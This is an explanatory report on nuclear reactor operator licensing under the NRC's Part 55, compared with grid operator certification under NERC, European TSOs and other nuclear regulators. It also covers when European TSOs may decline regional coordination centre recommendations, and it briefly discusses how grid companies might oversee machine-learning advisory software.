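Training for the license typically takes one to two years. Most companies use what the NRC calls a "systems approach to training", and NERC modeled the similar phrase in its training standard on this term. The NRC's definition includes revising the course based on how its graduates perform on the job.

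Trainees may operate the real controls if a licensed operator is present and directing them, much as NERC allows trainees to work at a grid desk. Before applying, each candidate must complete at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, on the plant or a suitable simulator. They might start up the reactor, dilute the boron during operation, or change power by 10 percent with the rods in manual control. On the simulator, they can also practice for equipment failures, including a dropped control rod or a malfunction in an automatic system that affects reactivity.

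### The written examination

The operator's examination samples 14 subjects, from reactor physics and heat transfer to the plant's own emergency procedures. Its questions come from the company's job analysis and from plant documents, including the safety analysis and reports of past incidents. Candidates at different plants therefore take different examinations, and may have to know how a particular pump behaves when it loses power.

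A candidate for a senior license is examined on the same subjects plus seven more. The additional subjects include the conditions in the plant's license, the reasons behind its operating limits, and how to assess a situation and choose the right procedure. Because senior operators direct other people's work, their examination puts more weight on judgment about the whole plant.

NUREG-1021, the NRC's manual of examination standards, sets the format and passing scores. The operator's examination has 75 multiple-choice questions, and candidates need 80 percent to pass. Senior operator candidates answer another 25 senior-level questions, and need 80 percent overall and at least 70 percent on the senior-level questions. The NRC used to test basic reactor theory in a separate national examination but now includes it in each plant's examination, according to its February slides.

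The company may write, supervise and grade the written examination, but it must follow NUREG-1021 and get the NRC's approval before using the questions. The NRC will do all of this work instead if the company prefers or the agency insists. The NRC writes at least four power-plant examinations a year to maintain its ability to do so, and companies write the rest. The agency assumes in its cost estimate that 45 sites a year copy examination papers, so companies probably write the large majority.

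A company short of operators has the same reason as a European TSO to make its test easy, but the NRC reviews every exam paper, which limits how easy the company can make it. Part 55 also forbids any activity that compromises an exam's integrity, regardless of intent. For example, an instructor who helps write the questions and then coaches one candidate on those topics could breach the rule without meaning to cheat. That holds even if someone discovers the coaching before the test, because the rule covers activities that would have affected fair administration "but for detection".

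### The operating test

NRC examiners conduct the operating test, although the company may prepare it. The test samples 13 abilities. Part of it takes place in the simulator, where a crew of candidates runs the plant through a series of faults, such as a pump failure, a false instrument reading and then a pipe break. The examiners watch whether each candidate notices the alarms, chooses the right procedure and keeps the plant within its limits. Working as part of a crew is one of the 13 abilities, so a candidate who takes the right action without telling anyone may still do badly.

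In the walk-through, the candidate performs separate tasks in the control room and in the plant. An examiner might ask how to start a diesel generator by hand after its automatic start has failed. At the generator, the candidate normally points to the switches and describes each step without operating them, since the plant may be running.

Examiners judge some errors more severely than others. According to the February slides, the grading is better aligned with safety significance, so a slow but harmless response presumably counts less against an applicant than a missed step that leaves the core without cooling.

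Candidates who fail either part may apply again after two months, with a statement from the company describing their extra training. They must wait six months after a second denial and two years after any later one. Someone who passed one part can ask to skip it the next time. The NRC can also waive some or all of the testing for people with extensive recent experience at a comparable plant, but only if they have learned the new plant's procedures.

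Roughly nine in ten candidates have passed in recent years. This is weak evidence about how hard the test is, because companies drop struggling trainees during the course and certify the rest as ready before the NRC tests them. The much lower pass rates reported for NERC's examinations come from a different pool of candidates, who do not need an employer's endorsement.

### When the simulator and the plant differ

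The operating test depends heavily on the simulator, so Part 55 regulates the simulator as well as the candidate. Companies normally use a plant-referenced simulator, which models the systems operators handle in one plant's control room and lets them follow that plant's procedures. It must respond to their actions as the plant would, in normal operation and in the accidents it is designed to represent. A company needs the NRC's approval to test candidates on another kind of simulator or on the plant itself.

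A simulator can become inaccurate when the plant it models changes. Suppose a company replaces the valves that control feedwater and the new ones open more slowly. Until the company updates the simulator, trainees will learn to expect water sooner than the real plant delivers it.

The company must test the simulator's performance throughout its life, correct any discrepancies, and keep each set of results for four years or until newer results replace them. If any test failures remain uncorrected when an operating test or a retraining inspection is due, the company must make those results available to the NRC beforehand. The relevant section sets no general deadline for corrections, so a simulator with a known fault can stay in use. The NRC reviews the test records to decide whether the simulator still resembles the plant closely enough for examinations.

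The simulator must meet stricter conditions if candidates use it for the five manipulations required for a license application. Its models of the reactor's physics and heat must match the most recent load of fuel, because a fresh core responds differently from a worn one. The company must also have shown that candidates can complete the manipulations without making exceptions for the simulator's faults or departing from the approved scenario. For instance, an instructor could not tell a candidate to ignore a reading that the simulator always gets wrong.

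The NRC was revising its guidance on simulators in 2026. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* describes a draft, DG-1384, that was open for comment until 15 May. The guide would be voluntary, and the draft does not change Part 55.

### The license and the crew

A successful candidate receives a license to operate specified controls at a named plant. If a site has several similar reactors, one license can cover more than one of them. The operator cannot transfer the license to anyone else, and it ends if the operator leaves the company.

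A crew needs operators to handle the controls and senior operators to direct them, although some senior licenses cover only fuel handling. The NRC sets minimum staffing in section 50.54 of its regulations, which contains conditions on the plant's own license. Under paragraph (k), a licensed operator or senior operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating.

Paragraph (m) requires a site with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. Two reactors that share a control room need two senior operators and three operators when either is running. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is in any condition other than cold shutdown or refueling. During refueling, a senior operator must directly supervise changes to the core and have no other duties while doing so.

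The NRC set these minimums on the assumption that people may have to act in an emergency. Reactors licensed under the newer Part 53 can use operators who are authorized by rule, without individual licenses, if their safety case does not rely on human action to mitigate events. Other paragraphs of section 50.54 cover operators' authority over the controls.

The minimums also affect how many people a company must train. With only four licensed people on a shift at a one-reactor site, a single absence puts the crew below the minimum, so companies keep extra license holders. The rule allows short gaps for unexpected absences if the company acts immediately to fill them.

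### Keeping the license

A license lasts six years, but the holder must keep working and passing tests. According to eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, current to 6 August 2026, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in the licensed role each calendar quarter. A training instructor or manager can therefore keep an active license by returning to the control room for about 60 hours every three months.

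Operators who work fewer shifts keep their license but cannot use it until they have spent at least 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague's direction. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. The company then certifies that the operator is ready to return.

Requalification, the continuing training and testing, runs in cycles of no more than 24 months. Every operator takes a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year, or about three written examinations and six operating tests over a six-year license. In the same period, a grid operator can renew a NERC certificate twice by attending courses.

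The standard program requires operators to rehearse some events every year, including leaks of reactor coolant and loss of electrical power. They rehearse others every two years, such as jammed control rods, a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects reactivity. That last exercise is the closest the program comes to practice in handling software errors, because the operator has to recognize that the automatic system is wrong and take over from it. Companies can propose a different program based on their own job analysis, but they need the NRC's approval to use it.

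The company normally gives and grades these tests itself, unlike the initial operating test. The NRC can examine operators directly, but it usually relies on the company's certification and inspects the program every two years. Its inspectors review the examinations and check that anyone who failed had further training and passed a retest before returning to duty. The NRC is therefore most independent of the company when an operator first qualifies. For the rest of a career that may last thirty years, the employer is usually the examiner, as at a European TSO, although a federal inspector checks its work.

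Duke Energy, which runs several nuclear plants, asked the NRC what should happen if an operator missed the examinations for a whole cycle. The NRC replied that the company should tell the NRC regional office when it suspends an operator from requalification and explain how it will ensure the person is fit to return. The NRC then confirms in a letter what it expects before the operator resumes licensed work.

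Operators must also stay fit for duty. They may not drink alcohol inside the plant's protected area, use illegal drugs anywhere, or work while impaired by a prescription or over-the-counter medicine. Part 26 of the NRC's regulations requires them to take drug and alcohol tests, including random ones. To reduce fatigue, it also limits their working hours in normal operation to 16 in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 hours, and 72 in any seven days.

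The fitness rules in Part 26 may also change. A Health Physics Society schedule lists them among the regulations that a separate proposal on security requirements would amend.

To renew a license after six years, the operator applies individually, with evidence of having worked safely and the approximate number of hours spent operating the plant. The NRC checks the operator's health, test results and past conduct, and whether the company still needs the operator. The NRC estimates that reporting and recordkeeping under Part 55 take about 171,000 hours a year across 63 power-reactor training programs and 31 at other reactors. It values that time at $54 million, which excludes the much larger cost of the training itself.

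### Action against an individual

An operator answers to the NRC personally, as well as to the employer. The agency can modify, suspend or revoke a license if the operator lied in the application, willfully broke a rule, behaved in a way that endangered the plant or failed a drug test. It can require the operator to provide more information under oath at any time while the license lasts. An operator must report a felony conviction within 30 days.

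As a lesser measure, the NRC can send an operator a notice of violation or a letter of reprimand, and it considers both when the license comes up for renewal. It can also impose civil fines on individuals, though it seldom does.

The same event can lead to action against both the company and its staff. In 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping or otherwise inattentive in the control room. The next year it proposed fining the company $1.25 million and individual operators much smaller amounts. Fining both would hold the company responsible for managers who tolerated the practice and put the violations on the operators' own federal records.

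Personal liability gives operators a reason to follow procedures even when a supervisor is in a hurry. It might also discourage them from reporting their own mistakes. Part 55 reduces this risk by reserving criminal penalties for willful violations, so an honest error at the controls is more likely to lead to retraining than prosecution.

### The 2026 proposal

The pending revision of Part 55 belongs to a larger rule called "Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", which would amend eight parts of the NRC's regulations, according to HPS. The rule has taken longer than the NRC expected in February, when its *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gave 7 May for the proposal and 23 November for the final rule. The White House office that reviews federal regulations did not receive the draft until 17 July, according to the Nuclear Innovation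 Alliance's *OIRA Tracker Fact Sheet* (2026).

The NRC announced the proposal on 11 September. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Routine License Updates* lists it as Federal Register document 2026-19568, so the 30-day comment period has probably begun. If the notice appeared on 14 September as expected, comments would close around 14 October. The proposal came four months behind the February schedule, so the final rule will probably miss its 23 November date too. Until the final rule takes effect, operators and companies must follow the current Part 55.

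In Hale's account of the NRC's summary, the only item on operators is a promise of more flexibility in licensing control-room staff. The rule would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants, so it could affect people who already hold licenses.

Companies want more flexibility in several areas, including license renewal. In comments to the NRC, Duke Energy suggested that the agency stop requiring each operator to apply every six years and instead renew licenses during the inspections it already makes every two years. Duke argued that the separate form is unnecessary because inspectors already review examination results and license conditions. It also wanted to drop the signatures on the form. The NRC answered that changing the renewal requirement would need a new rule, and that it would consider the comments while drafting this one.

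Duke has a good case that the two reviews overlap. But an inspection mainly examines the company's program, while a renewal application requires the NRC to decide whether a particular person should keep a license. If the NRC combined them, it would need another way to ensure that inspectors checked every operator's record, including reprimands, rather than a sample.

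## Portable credentials and site-specific licenses compared

A NERC certificate remains valid when an operator moves to another company, but a European TSO's certificate and an NRC license do not.

None of these regimes sets a retraining period for experienced recruits, so the times below are rough estimates based on the steps each requires.

### Changing employer

Suppose a grid operator works at a transmission desk in Georgia, holds NERC's transmission certificate and moves to a similar desk in Ohio. She keeps the certificate, its expiration date and the education hours she has earned toward renewal. Under NERC's standard PER-003-2, the new company could count her as a certified operator on her first day.

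Leaving her to work alone that night would be unwise. Her old company verified that she could perform the tasks on its list, but the new company has a different list. She has to learn new substations, screens, procedures and telephone contacts, which might take two to six months of working beside a colleague. Most of Ohio is in PJM's territory, so she may also need PJM's certificate. If the new job were at a balancing desk, she would have to pass another NERC examination.

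An operator who moves between two of Germany's four TSOs cannot work unsupervised until the new company has certified her, because the European Commission's training articles contain no procedure for one TSO to recognize another's certificate. The new company's training coordinator could excuse her from lessons in basic power engineering, but she must still pass a formal assessment. The process might take three months to a year.

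The move would be easier between neighboring companies, because she would already know some of the lines near the boundary and might have met her new colleagues at joint training sessions. A move from Germany to Portugal would be harder, partly because she would probably need Portuguese to work with the rest of her shift.

The reactor operator has to repeat the most. *Operators' Licenses* (1987), the text of Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations, limits her license to a named facility, so she would need a new one even to move to another plant owned by the same company. She has to complete the whole application again, including the medical examination and the five control manipulations, and can operate the controls only as a trainee until the NRC licenses her.

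The waiver for experience at a comparable plant may still excuse her from some of the testing, if she gained that experience within the two years before she applies. The NRC may accept her former employer's certification of her duties, responsibilities and rough number of hours at the controls. Even with a waiver, she has to learn the new plant's procedures, so she might be ready in six months to a year, compared with one to two years for an ordinary candidate.

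The formal wait before working on a new system ranges from none for a NERC operator to two years for a reactor operator. The practical difference is smaller, because all operators need months to learn an unfamiliar system. The main difference is whether anyone outside the company checks that they have learned it.

### Portability, examiners and simulators

Each of the three regimes makes three separate choices: whether the qualification is portable, who examines the candidate, and whether the candidate has to perform on a simulator. Ranking the regimes from loose to strict, with NERC at one end and the NRC at the other, treats these choices as one.

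NERC and NRC candidates take an exam given by a body outside their company, which the European rules do not require. An operator can use a NERC credential elsewhere, but not an NRC license or a qualification from a European TSO. Only the NRC requires operators to pass a simulator test.

None of the three sets of rules combines a portable qualification with a simulator test, but aviation does. Airline pilots qualify for a type of aircraft, usually in a simulator, and keep that rating when they join another airline that flies the same type, though the new airline still teaches them its own procedures. This works because two aircraft of the same type are nearly identical, whereas every transmission network is different. A portable simulator test for grid operators would have to use an invented network. It could test how they diagnose a problem and work with a crew, but not whether they know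 their own substations.

### Reactor operators in Canada, Britain and France

Canada's nuclear regulator certifies reactor operators individually, as the American one does, but leaves more of the examining to the companies.

Under the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's (CNSC) *REGDOC-2.2.3, Personnel Certification, Volume III*, each certificate names the worker, the company, the plant and the position, and lasts five years. The second version of the rules dates from October 2023, according to the CNSC's *Document History of REGDOC-2.2.3, Personnel Certification, Volume III* (2023). The rules bind a plant when its license refers to them. Bruce Power, Ontario Power Generation and New Brunswick Power applied to amend their licenses for this purpose, according to the CNSC's *Reference Package for CMD 24-H110*.

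If the operator in the example moved between two Canadian plants of comparable design, her certificate would not transfer, but the new company could excuse her from general-knowledge training and the general-knowledge examination if she had already passed equivalents. She would still have to complete everything else, including the training and examinations on the new plant. The company would grant the exemption at its own risk, because the CNSC can refuse to certify her if it decides that the earlier training was not equivalent.

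At the existing Canadian power plants, she would also have to work 360 hours under supervision in the new position, which is 30 twelve-hour shifts, or about two months on a normal rotation. A manager would then interview her and decide whether the company would present her for certification. If the new plant differed significantly in design, she would have to start the full training program like any other recruit.

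Returning to the job after leaving is also easier in Canada than in the United States. If she left, her Canadian certificate would become inactive but remain valid until its expiration date, whereas an American license would end that day. If she returned to the same job after two years, with the certificate still in force, she would need refresher training, simulator sessions and supervised shifts, but no new certification examination.

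In Canada, the company's own examiners write, run and grade the examinations for control-room staff on behalf of the regulator, the CNSC. The CNSC bars them from examining anyone they have trained, and neither trainers nor examiners may benefit financially from a high pass rate. These rules reduce the risk that a company will examine its own staff too leniently, but they do not eliminate it, because the examiners still work for a company that needs staff.

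In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site's licence decides which individuals are qualified. Licence Condition 12, as published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), requires the licensee to ensure that only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" perform duties that may affect safety. The licensee must also have arrangements for appointing "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where appropriate. In guidance on a related condition, ONR explains that the operations needing such control and supervision are generally those most important for safety.

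Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the company's system for choosing and training reactor operators. When NNB GenCo applied for a license to build and run Hinkley Point C in Somerset, ONR assessed its arrangements under License Condition 12 before construction began. For later inspections, ONR gives inspectors a guide to the condition and tells them to set priorities according to risk. If an operator moved to Hinkley Point C from Sizewell B, which has a different licensee, NNB GenCo would have to decide whether to authorize her.

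France probably works much the same way. EDF, which runs all the country's power reactors, is usually described as authorizing its own operators. A letter from the nuclear safety authority, ASN (2021), records an inspection of how EDF defined and delivered training for the staff who operate its reactors. Inspectors visited EDF's nuclear production division on 3 May 2021 and its training unit on 11 May. The letter is good evidence that the regulator checks the training system, but weaker evidence of who authorizes each operator. ASN became part of a new authority, ASNR, in 2025.

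| Regime | What the operator can use at a new employer | Who examines | Simulator test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | The certificate, for the same kinds of desk | NERC | None |
| European TSOs | Experience | The employer | Each TSO decides |
| United States (NRC) | Experience, which may support a waiver | The NRC, often using papers the company wrote | Yes, unless the NRC approves a test on the plant itself |
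| Canada (CNSC) | Credit for general knowledge | The company's examiners, acting for the CNSC | Yes, or an approved alternative |
| Britain (ONR) | Experience | The employer, under arrangements ONR reviews | Depends on those arrangements |

None of the nuclear regimes lets an operator carry full authority from one plant to another, but they differ on who should examine operators. Anyone who proposes "nuclear-style" licensing for the grid therefore has to choose which regime to follow. A European TSO already decides for itself who may work alone, much as a British nuclear company does, but no regulator reviews the TSO's arrangements as closely as ONR reviews the nuclear company's.

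### The case for a portable certificate

Most of the physics an operator uses is the same everywhere, so she does not need to prove that she understands it again when she changes employers. One objection to portable credentials is that a newcomer is more likely to confuse two substations with similar names than to make a mistake about voltage in general.

Portability also helps companies fill vacancies. A small utility that loses three operators can hire certified replacements and teach them only the local system. If it had to train each one for a year, the remaining staff would work more overtime, and tired operators make more mistakes. However, hiring from another company does not increase the total number of operators. A company that spends heavily on training may also lose people to one that spends the money on higher salaries, which gives it less reason to train them well.

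A third argument is that a common certificate guarantees the same minimum standard everywhere. NERC's certificate does, but the guarantee comes from the common examination and has little to do with portability. The NRC sets the same pass mark for written examinations at every power plant, yet its licenses are non-transferable. European TSOs could likewise agree on a shared examination and keep issuing their own certificates.

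### The case for a site-specific license

Two plants with the same model of reactor can behave differently in an emergency. Suppose electric motors drive the main feedwater pumps at one plant and steam turbines drive them at the other. If both plants lose outside power, the electric pumps stop at once, while the steam-driven ones may keep turning for a while. An operator who moves from one plant to the other needs to know about this difference before a power loss occurs.

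Experience can make an operator more likely to make mistakes on new equipment. If a red breaker symbol meant "closed" on her old screens and means "open" on the new ones, ten years of habit will push her toward the wrong answer, especially when she is in a hurry. A beginner would not have that habit. An examination on the new equipment gives an examiner a chance to catch the mistake before she works alone.

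Defenders of portability can argue that a company can teach operators the necessary local knowledge without a site-specific license. NERC's system relies on companies to do this, so the quality of its local check depends on the company that runs it.

Because the license is tied to the plant, an American reactor operator who resigns gives it up and may spend a year or more earning another. This makes it harder for her to leave a badly run plant, and could make her more reluctant to argue with its managers about safety. Federal law protects nuclear workers who report safety problems, but an operator who leaves after reporting one still needs a new license to work at another plant.

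A two-part qualification would meet most of these objections. The general part would be portable, and the local part would be a demanding test on the site's equipment, which an operator would have to pass before working alone. Canada comes close by giving credit for general knowledge. NERC's certificate and company training also form two parts, but only the certificate has a common standard.

### Whether the type of qualification affects performance

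The arguments for portable credentials and for site-specific licenses both rest mostly on reasoning about how people learn. Pass rates cannot show which type of qualification produces better operators, because the examinations and the pools of candidates differ. Enforcement cases cannot show this either. The operators found inattentive at Peach Bottom held site-specific federal licenses, but nothing about the case suggests that portable ones would have kept them alert.

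Comparing accident records would not help much. Reactor crews and grid operators differ in staffing, procedures and equipment as well as qualifications. Serious events are also rare enough that chance would affect any comparison.

A better study would change one thing at a time. Researchers could give the same simulator exercises to operators who had recently transferred and to colleagues who had trained at the site from the start, then repeat them a year later. If the transferred operators did worse at first on local faults but equally well on general ones, that would support a portable general examination with a strict local test. Canadian companies may choose whether to grant the general-knowledge exemption, so researchers could also compare transferred workers who received it with those who did not. They would have to allow for companies probably giving the exemption to stronger candidates.

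### When the software changes and the operator stays

New control-room software can change an operator's work as much as a new employer can. Suppose our operator stays in Georgia, but her company replaces the program that ranks likely overloads with a machine learning model. She still works on the same network, but now has to judge when to trust the model's rankings.

The new model does not affect her NERC certificate. She can meet NERC's continuing education requirement without taking a course on the model, and her company has to verify her ability to use it only if the company decides that the model changes one of her listed tasks. If the company treats the model as a faster version of the old program, no verification is required.

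A site-specific regime has more points at which operators can be trained and tested on a change such as new software. The Code of Federal Regulations requires every licensed operator in the standard American retraining program to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures. The simulator and the examinations also change with the plant, so an operator should encounter new software in training and may encounter it again in her next annual test. Her license stays valid throughout, and approval of the new equipment is a separate matter.

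The Canadian rules are more explicit about timing. Companies must give certified workers update training "promptly" after a change to plant systems and formally evaluate their knowledge and performance. If a safety-critical change takes effect before a crew can attend the training, the CNSC advises the company to tell the crew about the change at shift handover.

Site-specific certification alone does not guarantee any of this, because a European TSO can test its operators on the tool they use but may choose not to.

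Machine learning makes the choice harder because a model can change without changing what the operator's screen looks like. If engineers retrain the overload model on last winter's data, it may miss a problem it used to catch or give a warning that operators have never seen. Even a strict site-specific regime would detect this only if the company treated retraining as a change to the system, put the new version on the simulator and gave operators exercises in which the model's advice was wrong.

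## When European operators may decline a regional recommendation

A certificate lets an operator work alone, but it doesn't determine whether they must follow a conflicting recommendation from outside the control room. In the EU, such recommendations often come from a regional coordination centre (RCC). EU law limits when a transmission system operator (TSO) may refuse an RCC's proposal and requires the TSO to give reasons.

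### What a single TSO cannot see

Electricity divides among all available paths, with more flowing where resistance is lower, regardless of the route in a trading contract. When wind farms in northern Germany supply Bavaria, some of the power travels through Poland and the Czech Republic and re-enters Germany from the east. Polish operators can measure this flow but did not schedule the generation behind it. A German operator who rearranges generation to relieve a German line may overload a Polish one without noticing.

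ACER (2019) issued common rules for deciding which equipment belongs in each TSO's observability area. But operators who monitor that area still may not know what their neighbors plan to do next, and two TSOs that relieve their own overloads separately can undo each other's work.

An RCC merges forecasts from the TSOs into a common grid model. Each TSO forecasts the state of its own network, including which lines will be in service and how much each power station will produce. The RCC's security analysis is a contingency analysis of the merged grid.

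When a flow exceeds a limit, the RCC looks for remedial actions. Switching a line may be enough. A more expensive option is redispatch, which lowers output at one power station and raises it at another to change the flows without changing total generation.

Coreso in Brussels and TSCNET in Munich do this for central Europe. Their monitoring report for 2025 (Coreso and TSCNET, 2026) describes the evening routine. TSOs deliver the next day's models by 18:00, discuss the results on a conference call at 21:00 and usually finish by 22:00. A new analysis then starts at a quarter past every hour, and any TSO can ask for another call.

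The quality of the proposals depends on the grid models used to produce them. The RCCs are moving to a more detailed pan-European format, but some national models pass validation and still fail to merge. Coreso and TSCNET did not reach the target of publishing 80 percent of day-ahead models in the new format until December 2025, and their security analysis still uses the old format.

### Coordinated actions and recommendations

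The 2017 System Operation Guideline lets a TSO decide whether to follow each regional recommendation. Under Article 78, a TSO that declines one must tell the regional body why, but the Guideline does not restrict the reasons for declining.

The European Commission had already proposed a stronger rule in its 2016 draft, which would have let "regional operational centres" make binding decisions on some tasks, according to the glossary entry *Regional Coordination Centre (RCC)*. Regulation (EU) 2019/943, which the EU adopted in June 2019, is a compromise. It outranks the Guideline, and its Article 42 gives the RCCs two instruments.

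RCCs issue coordinated actions for two of their 16 tasks: security analysis and calculating how much power can be traded across borders. They issue recommendations for the rest, which include outage planning and short-term forecasts of supply shortages. The member states in a region can jointly allow RCCs to issue coordinated actions for these tasks too.

| | Guideline recommendation | Article 42 recommendation | Article 42 coordinated action |
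|---|---|---|---|
| When the TSO may refuse | Whenever it decides to | Whenever it can give a justification | Only if the action would breach operational security limits |
| What the TSO must provide | An explanation | A justification | Detailed reasons |
| Who receives it | The regional body | The RCC and the region's other TSOs | The RCC and the region's other TSOs |

Article 42 requires the TSO to send its reasons "without undue delay", but sets no specific time limit. After a TSO refuses a coordinated action, the RCC must assess how the refusal affects the other TSOs and may propose a different set of actions.

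A TSO can also ask the RCC to review a coordinated action or a recommendation, which the RCC then confirms or changes. The TSO must carry out a coordinated action during the review unless doing so would breach its security limits.

Each TSO defines those limits itself, mainly as maximum currents and acceptable voltage ranges. A TSO that sets cautious limits can therefore refuse more recommendations than one that runs its lines close to their physical capability. But it has to set the limits in advance, so it would struggle to justify lowering one in response to an expensive request.

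Article 46 also requires each RCC to publish an annual report on the actions and recommendations it issued, how far the TSOs implemented them and what resulted. The TSOs remain responsible for security.

### A proposal that moves the overload

Suppose a line in country B can carry 1,000 megawatts. The RCC's analysis for the next day shows the line would carry 1,080 if a nearby transformer failed. The RCC asks the TSO in country A to shift 400 megawatts of generation from a northern power station to a southern one. Each megawatt A shifts takes 0.25 megawatts off B's line, so the flow after a transformer failure would fall by 100, to 980.

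A's operator checks the proposal on her own network model. One of A's lines is due to carry 850 megawatts and has a limit of 900. Each megawatt shifted adds 0.2 megawatts to that line, so the full 400 would add 80 and overload it at 930. The RCC did not see this overload because its version of the model still has a parallel line carrying part of the flow. A took that line out of service for urgent repairs after sending its model.

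If the proposal is a recommendation, A can decline it and give as its justification the overload or the expense of the southern power station. If the proposal is a coordinated action, A can refuse because of the overload but not because of the cost. If it refuses, it must tell the RCC and the region's other TSOs about the missing line, the expected 930 megawatts and the limit of 900.

The RCC can use this information to find a better solution. With the parallel line removed from its model, it finds that A can safely shift 200 megawatts, which brings A's own line to 890 and B's to 1,030. B then shifts 120 megawatts between two of its own power stations. If each of those takes 0.3 megawatts off the line, the flow falls by another 36, to 994. (This assumes that B's shift has almost no effect on A's line.)

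Article 42 does not cover partial compliance, so it is unclear whether A would have had to make the safe 200-megawatt shift before the RCC revised its proposal. In practice, the two operators would probably settle this on the evening call.

### How often TSOs refuse

Nobody can yet measure how often TSOs refuse coordinated actions on security, because the RCCs have not started issuing them. None of the five RCCs recorded a coordinated action on capacity calculation or security analysis for 2024, according to ACER's *Regional Coordination Centres’ (RCC) reporting obligations in 2024* (2025). Coreso and TSCNET issued none in 2025 either.

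The main reason is that the new security process is years late. ACER's *Decision No 33/2020* concerned the method for the Core region, which covers much of the continent between France and Romania. The full process was due to start in mid-2025, but ACER now expects it in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Coreso and TSCNET paused work on the software it needs during 2025 and had not confirmed a new timetable by early 2026.

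Until then, TSOs and RCCs agree on remedial actions through an older process that began as voluntary cooperation. Coreso and TSCNET do not publish how many proposals TSOs reject under this process. They also recommend canceling planned outages that conflict with each other, but omit the results from their report because the TSOs and RCCs have not agreed on a formal regional procedure. In 2025, ACER found that some RCCs tracked whether TSOs adopted their outage planning solutions and others did not.

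The Nordic RCC reports that it agreed on 17 recommendations with the Nordic TSOs while planning outages for 2025. The TSOs followed nine and took action. In five more cases, they "followed the recommendation and concluded on no action". Each of these could be a refusal, or a case in which a TSO looked into a problem as asked and found nothing to fix. The RCC does not know what happened in the other three. Because those eight cases are unclear, the refusal rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly half.

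A clearer refusal followed the Balkan blackout of June 2024. RCC investigators recommended that TSOs update their grid models at least every four hours, so that analysis during the day would reflect lines that had gone out of service. Twenty of the 35 TSOs concerned already did so. By December 2025, one of the other 15 had told the RCCs that it could not comply and given a justification, which Coreso and TSCNET do not reproduce. The remaining 14 had still not finished and had until June 2026 to do so.

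The best-documented refusals concern capacity markets, in which countries pay power stations to be available in future years. RCCs recommend how much foreign capacity each market should admit. Belgium, France and Poland all declined to use the figures that Coreso and TSCNET calculated in 2025:

- Belgium objected that the underlying European study did not use its minister's chosen scenario, which assumed that fewer French nuclear plants would be available.
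- The French TSO, RTE, considered that the same study did not adequately reflect France's dependence on nuclear power and its sensitivity to cold weather.
- Poland's energy ministry used the same inputs but recalculated the result, because Polish law groups the country's borders differently.

These reasons are sensible, and the RCCs can act on them by using better scenarios. But they concern market rules for future years, and in Belgium and Poland the government made the final decision, so they are weak evidence of what an operator would do with a redispatch proposal at 21:00.

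There is much more data on daily disagreements over cross-border trading capacity. An RCC calculates how much power can safely cross a border, and the TSOs can reduce that amount when they check it against local conditions. The 2025 figures below come from Coreso and TSCNET, and the 2024 figures come from ACER.

| Borders and year | Day-ahead results with no TSO reduction | Same-day results with no TSO reduction |
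|---|---|---|
| Northern Italy, 2024 | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Northern Italy, 2025 | 19.3% | 44.8% |
| South-west Europe, 2024 | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| Greece–Bulgaria, 2024 | 82.3% | 83.8% |
| Bulgaria–Romania, 2024 | 59.4% | 62.9% |

TSOs on Italy's northern borders reduced about four in five day-ahead results in 2025. Part of the increase in reductions may be a reporting error, since at least one TSO may have submitted unchanged values that the system counted as reductions. Maintenance and heavy loading probably contributed too.

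When the calculated capacity was very low, the process replaced it with a higher minimum. TSOs often cut this minimum because they judged that it did not reflect the actual risks. In those cases they were correcting a rule, and may not have disagreed with the RCC's calculation.

These reductions are not refusals under Article 42, because the TSOs' check is a normal step in the calculation. But they show that local operators routinely change regional results when the procedure makes it easy, and that some do so far more often than others. In the two months after the Nordic region introduced a new calculation method in October 2024, Sweden's TSO made 2,255 manual adjustments and Norway's made 137.

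ACER has asked the RCCs to monitor whether TSOs implement their recommendations and, when a TSO does not, to explain why. Without that information, an RCC cannot know whether the TSO declined because it found an error or because it wanted to avoid the expense.

### Orders from a North American reliability coordinator

A North American reliability coordinator can issue real-time orders to the companies in its area. Under NERC's standard IRO-001-4, in effect since April 2017, a company must comply with its coordinator's operating instructions unless it physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A company that cannot comply must inform the coordinator.

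NERC defines an operating instruction as a command to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. A discussion of possible options does not count, so the operator can debate a suggestion such as "You might want to lower the northern power station's output." If the coordinator says, "Lower the northern power station's output by 400 megawatts now", the operator has to repeat the instruction back and carry it out, unless an exception applies.

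In the redispatch example, A's operator could refuse this command too, because it would push a line past its rating. She would say so on the same call, and the coordinator would have to find another solution within minutes. Cost would not be a valid reason for her to refuse.

On paper, this is close to a coordinated action, since both bind the company unless its own grid would suffer. The larger difference is who handles an emergency. The reliability coordinator watches the grid continuously and has a duty to act when its area is in danger. An RCC mostly sends its analysis hours ahead, and each TSO then handles whatever happens. Even if Europe adopted the North American wording, it would still have no regional control room ready to give the orders.

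### Applying the rule to machine advice

A grid company could copy parts of Article 42 for software that recommends actions. An operator who rejected a recommendation would record the reason, and an engineer would review it. In the redispatch example, the refusal revealed an outage missing from the model. Fifty similar refusals might show that the software regularly receives outage data too late.

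The company would also remain responsible for the result, as a TSO does when it follows an RCC's recommendation. It could not excuse an overload by saying that the software had recommended the switching. That responsibility would give the company a reason to check the advice, and to withdraw a tool if operators cannot check its advice in the time available.

There is less reason to make a machine's advice binding by default than an RCC's. TSOs must defer to an RCC on security because it can analyze flows across several countries. A program that uses the same data as the operator beside it has no such advantage. It may be faster or more accurate, but the company would have to show that with tests. A security exception would also be useless unless the operator had another way to find the overload, such as the separate calculation A's operator used.

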